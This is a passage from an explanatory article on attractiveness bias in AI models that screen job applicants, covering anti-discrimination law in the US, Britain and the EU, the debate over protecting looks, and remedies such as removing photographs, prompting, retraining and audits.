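This example assumes that the bias lowers women's selection rate. The finding that a beauty filter changes models' judgements of women more than of men doesn't imply that it does. A model could reward attractive women and penalise plain ones by equal amounts, as in this invented case with equal numbers in each group:

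| Selected for interview | Attractive | Plain | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| Men | 55% | 45% | 50% |

If women and men do equally well overall, the four-fifths rule is satisfied, even if plain women do worse than equally plain men. Because those women and men differ only in sex, the better claim is disparate treatment, which means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. In 1971 the US Supreme Court ruled on a company that hired fathers of young children but not mothers. It held that the company could not have one hiring policy for women and another for men, even though it employed many women. However, applicants claiming disparate treatment must normally prove intent, and it is unclear how a court would find intent in a model's weights.

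### Disparate impact in 2026

An executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles complaints about job discrimination, then told its staff to close pending disparate-impact complaints. But Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and an executive order can't repeal a statute, so applicants can still sue employers themselves. Some states also have their own rules. Since January 2026, Illinois has forbidden employers to use AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group.

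Age claims are harder to win. Kolli and colleagues found that age made a significant difference in 78% of their scenarios on average, and old faces tended to get less favourable answers. But under the federal age discrimination law, which protects people aged 40 and over, an employer needs only a reasonable factor other than age to justify a disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts have ruled that job applicants, unlike employees, can't bring disparate-impact claims under that law.

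### Indirect discrimination in Britain and the EU

An older applicant would have a better chance in Europe. Britain's Equality Act 2010 and the EU's equality directives forbid indirect discrimination, which is much like disparate impact. The applicant must identify a neutral practice, such as giving a model applicants' photographs, and show that it puts people of a certain age, sex or race at a particular disadvantage. The employer must then show that the practice is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim.

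British law sets no fixed four-fifths threshold and covers applicants of every age. An employer might say that it wanted confident staff for a sales team. That aim is legitimate, but a photograph is poor evidence of confidence and an interview is better, so the employer probably couldn't justify the practice. The plain women in the table might also have a claim for direct discrimination, which doesn't require a hostile motive.

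The EU's AI Act adds duties that apply before anyone complains. It classes systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. Their makers have to manage risks, document the system, keep logs and make human oversight possible. They also have to check the training and test data for biases that could lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law. Employers have to assign competent people to oversee the system and tell candidates that it is in use. The Act doesn't name attractiveness, so a maker would have to look for attractiveness bias mainly where it could lead to discrimination by sex, age or race.

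These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for hiring systems. A separate ban on inferring emotions at work has applied since February 2025. It could cover software that infers nervousness in an interview, but not software that only gives attractive people higher scores.

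### Should the law protect looks?

The philosopher Heather Widdows, in *Beauty privilege and the shame that keeps us quiet*, argues that lookism belongs with racism and sexism, and asks why people take it less seriously. She rejects the defence that preferring beauty is natural, because people once defended racism and sexism in the same way and societies teach children to control many natural impulses. She also doubts that appearance is trivial or that attention to lookism would make looks matter even more, and says that ignoring the problem has not made them matter less. Her own explanation is shame, since people who complain about lookism may have to describe themselves as ugly.

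Meagher discusses the legal scholar Deborah Rhode's argument that discrimination against unattractive and overweight people is systematic enough to need a legal remedy. Rhode also points out that appearance can express religion, culture or politics. Employers who reject dreadlocks or a Sikh's uncut hair may therefore be penalising people for their beliefs or culture.

Critics of laws against appearance discrimination object that no clear line separates attractive people from unattractive ones, that courts would face weak claims they could not check, and that the state would be regulating personal taste. Some warn that such laws could lead to totalitarianism. Louis Tietje and Steven Cresap argued in 2005 that appearance is a legitimate qualification if it improves a company's performance.

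The objection about vagueness is weaker for AI decisions than for human ones. A court doesn't need to decide who is ugly if it can check whether changing the photograph changes the AI's score. A regulator could run that test without any applicant having to complain, which would also avoid the shame that Widdows describes.

Jobs where looks affect performance are a harder problem. Widdows accepts that height limits for jockeys and weight limits for boxers are not lookism, and Victoria exempts modelling. By Tietje and Cresap's argument, a shop could also hire for looks if its customers bought more from good-looking staff. But the same reasoning would let it hire only white staff if its customers preferred them, which American law forbids. Anyone who wants to allow the first and not the second has to explain why bias against plain people is less serious than racial bias, which is hard to do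 given the size of the pay gaps linked to looks.

Meagher proposes a compromise in which the law would protect features that people can't easily change, with exceptions for artistic work, private life and safety. Employers could still judge chosen features, such as most tattoos, unless these express a protected attribute such as religion. This would cover face shape but few of the clothing effects that Kolli and colleagues measured. It seems a reasonable place to draw the line, although poor applicants can't always afford better clothes.

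### Removing the photograph

The surest remedy is not to give the model a picture, because every other remedy depends on the model ignoring a face it has been shown. The experiment by Yu and colleagues also supports leaving pictures out, since headshots increased the direct effect of race or gender in some comparisons. They advise employers to consider whether the job requires a photograph at all.

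Leaving out photographs doesn't remove biases that work through names or career histories, and it only delays attractiveness bias if a recruiter or another model later sees the candidate on video. There is some evidence from human recruiters that leaving out photographs helps women. In a field experiment in Israel, Bradley Ruffle and Ze'ev Shtudiner found that women who sent no photograph got more replies than either attractive or plain women who sent one. Attractive men did better with a photograph than without, so a ban on photographs would remove that advantage.

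### Telling the model to ignore looks

Instructing a model not to judge people by their physical characteristics is easy, but the evidence that this reduces bias is mixed, and none of it measures attractiveness bias. *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, wrote stories. When researchers told the model not to judge people by race, gender, age, body type or other physical characteristics, its gender bias score fell by about 8%, from 27.32 to 25.22.

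Targeted instructions worked much better in *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models* (2026). They almost eliminated stereotyping about disability in nearly all the models tested, and in most they cut unsupported interpretation by more than 30 percentage points.

The tasks may explain the difference, because a model can stick to what is visible when it describes a picture, but has to invent things about the person when it writes a story. Scoring an applicant falls in between, since the model has to go beyond what it sees but has a résumé to rely on. Researchers could test whether the instruction helps with scoring by attaching the original and filtered portraits to résumés and having a model score them with and without it.

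### Letting the model say "cannot tell"

"Cannot tell" is the right answer to most questions about a stranger's honesty or intelligence. Gulati and colleagues did not allow that response, arguing that users expect general-purpose models to give an answer. They also mention that GPT-4's safeguards often stopped it from responding to a picture of a single face, which shows that developers can train a model to decline. Nobody has measured whether offering a neutral option reduces attractiveness bias.

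Letting a model decline to answer could also shift the bias to which people it declines to judge. If it answers "confident" for attractive faces and "cannot tell" for plain ones, the attractive applicants still have an advantage. A test would therefore have to compare how often the model declines for each group, as well as what it answers when it doesn't. A system that has to rank 500 applicants can't decline to rank them, so this remedy suits questions about character better than hiring scores.

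### Retraining

No one has published results from retraining a multimodal model to reduce attractiveness bias. One promising method would be to show the model the original and filtered versions of the same portrait and penalise it whenever its answers differ. The model might learn to ignore only what that filter changes and still respond to other signs of attractiveness, so researchers would have to test it with a different filter and with unedited faces.

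Ordinary safety training may not be enough to remove the bias. Gulati and colleagues cite research on text models in which training on human feedback reduced explicit biases well but implicit ones much less. A model could learn not to call anyone ugly and still give plain applicants lower scores. Some methods for reducing bias also make models noticeably worse at general tasks, according to *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*.

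### Audits, and why fixing one bias can worsen another

An employer needs an audit to know whether a remedy has reduced bias, but current audit rules mostly leave out attractiveness. New York City has required yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. These audits have to compare selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, but they don't have to cover age or attractiveness.

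This gap matters because a correction for one attribute can increase the bias about another. Gulati and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which reducing bias on one attribute, such as gender, could intensify bias on another, such as race, and they suggest that the same may happen with attractiveness. Nobody has tested this, but an invented example shows how it could. A developer finds that a model gives men an average of 65 points and women 60, and retrains it until the averages match:

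| Average score | Attractive women | Plain women | All women | Attractive men | Plain men | All men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 60 | 65 |
| After | 80 | 50 | 65 | 70 | 60 | 65 |

The gender gap has disappeared, but only because attractive women gained 10 points. Plain women gained nothing, so the gap between attractive and plain women has grown from 20 points to 30. The new model would still pass an audit that compared only men with women. If the more attractive applicants also tended to look younger or have lighter skin in their photographs, the correction could worsen age or race bias as well.

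Adding five points to every woman's score would leave the gap between more and less attractive women unchanged, and it would probably be illegal in the United States, where Title VII forbids employers to adjust the results of employment tests on the basis of sex or race. Removing the photograph avoids both problems, because it treats every applicant alike and takes away the information that the bias depends on.
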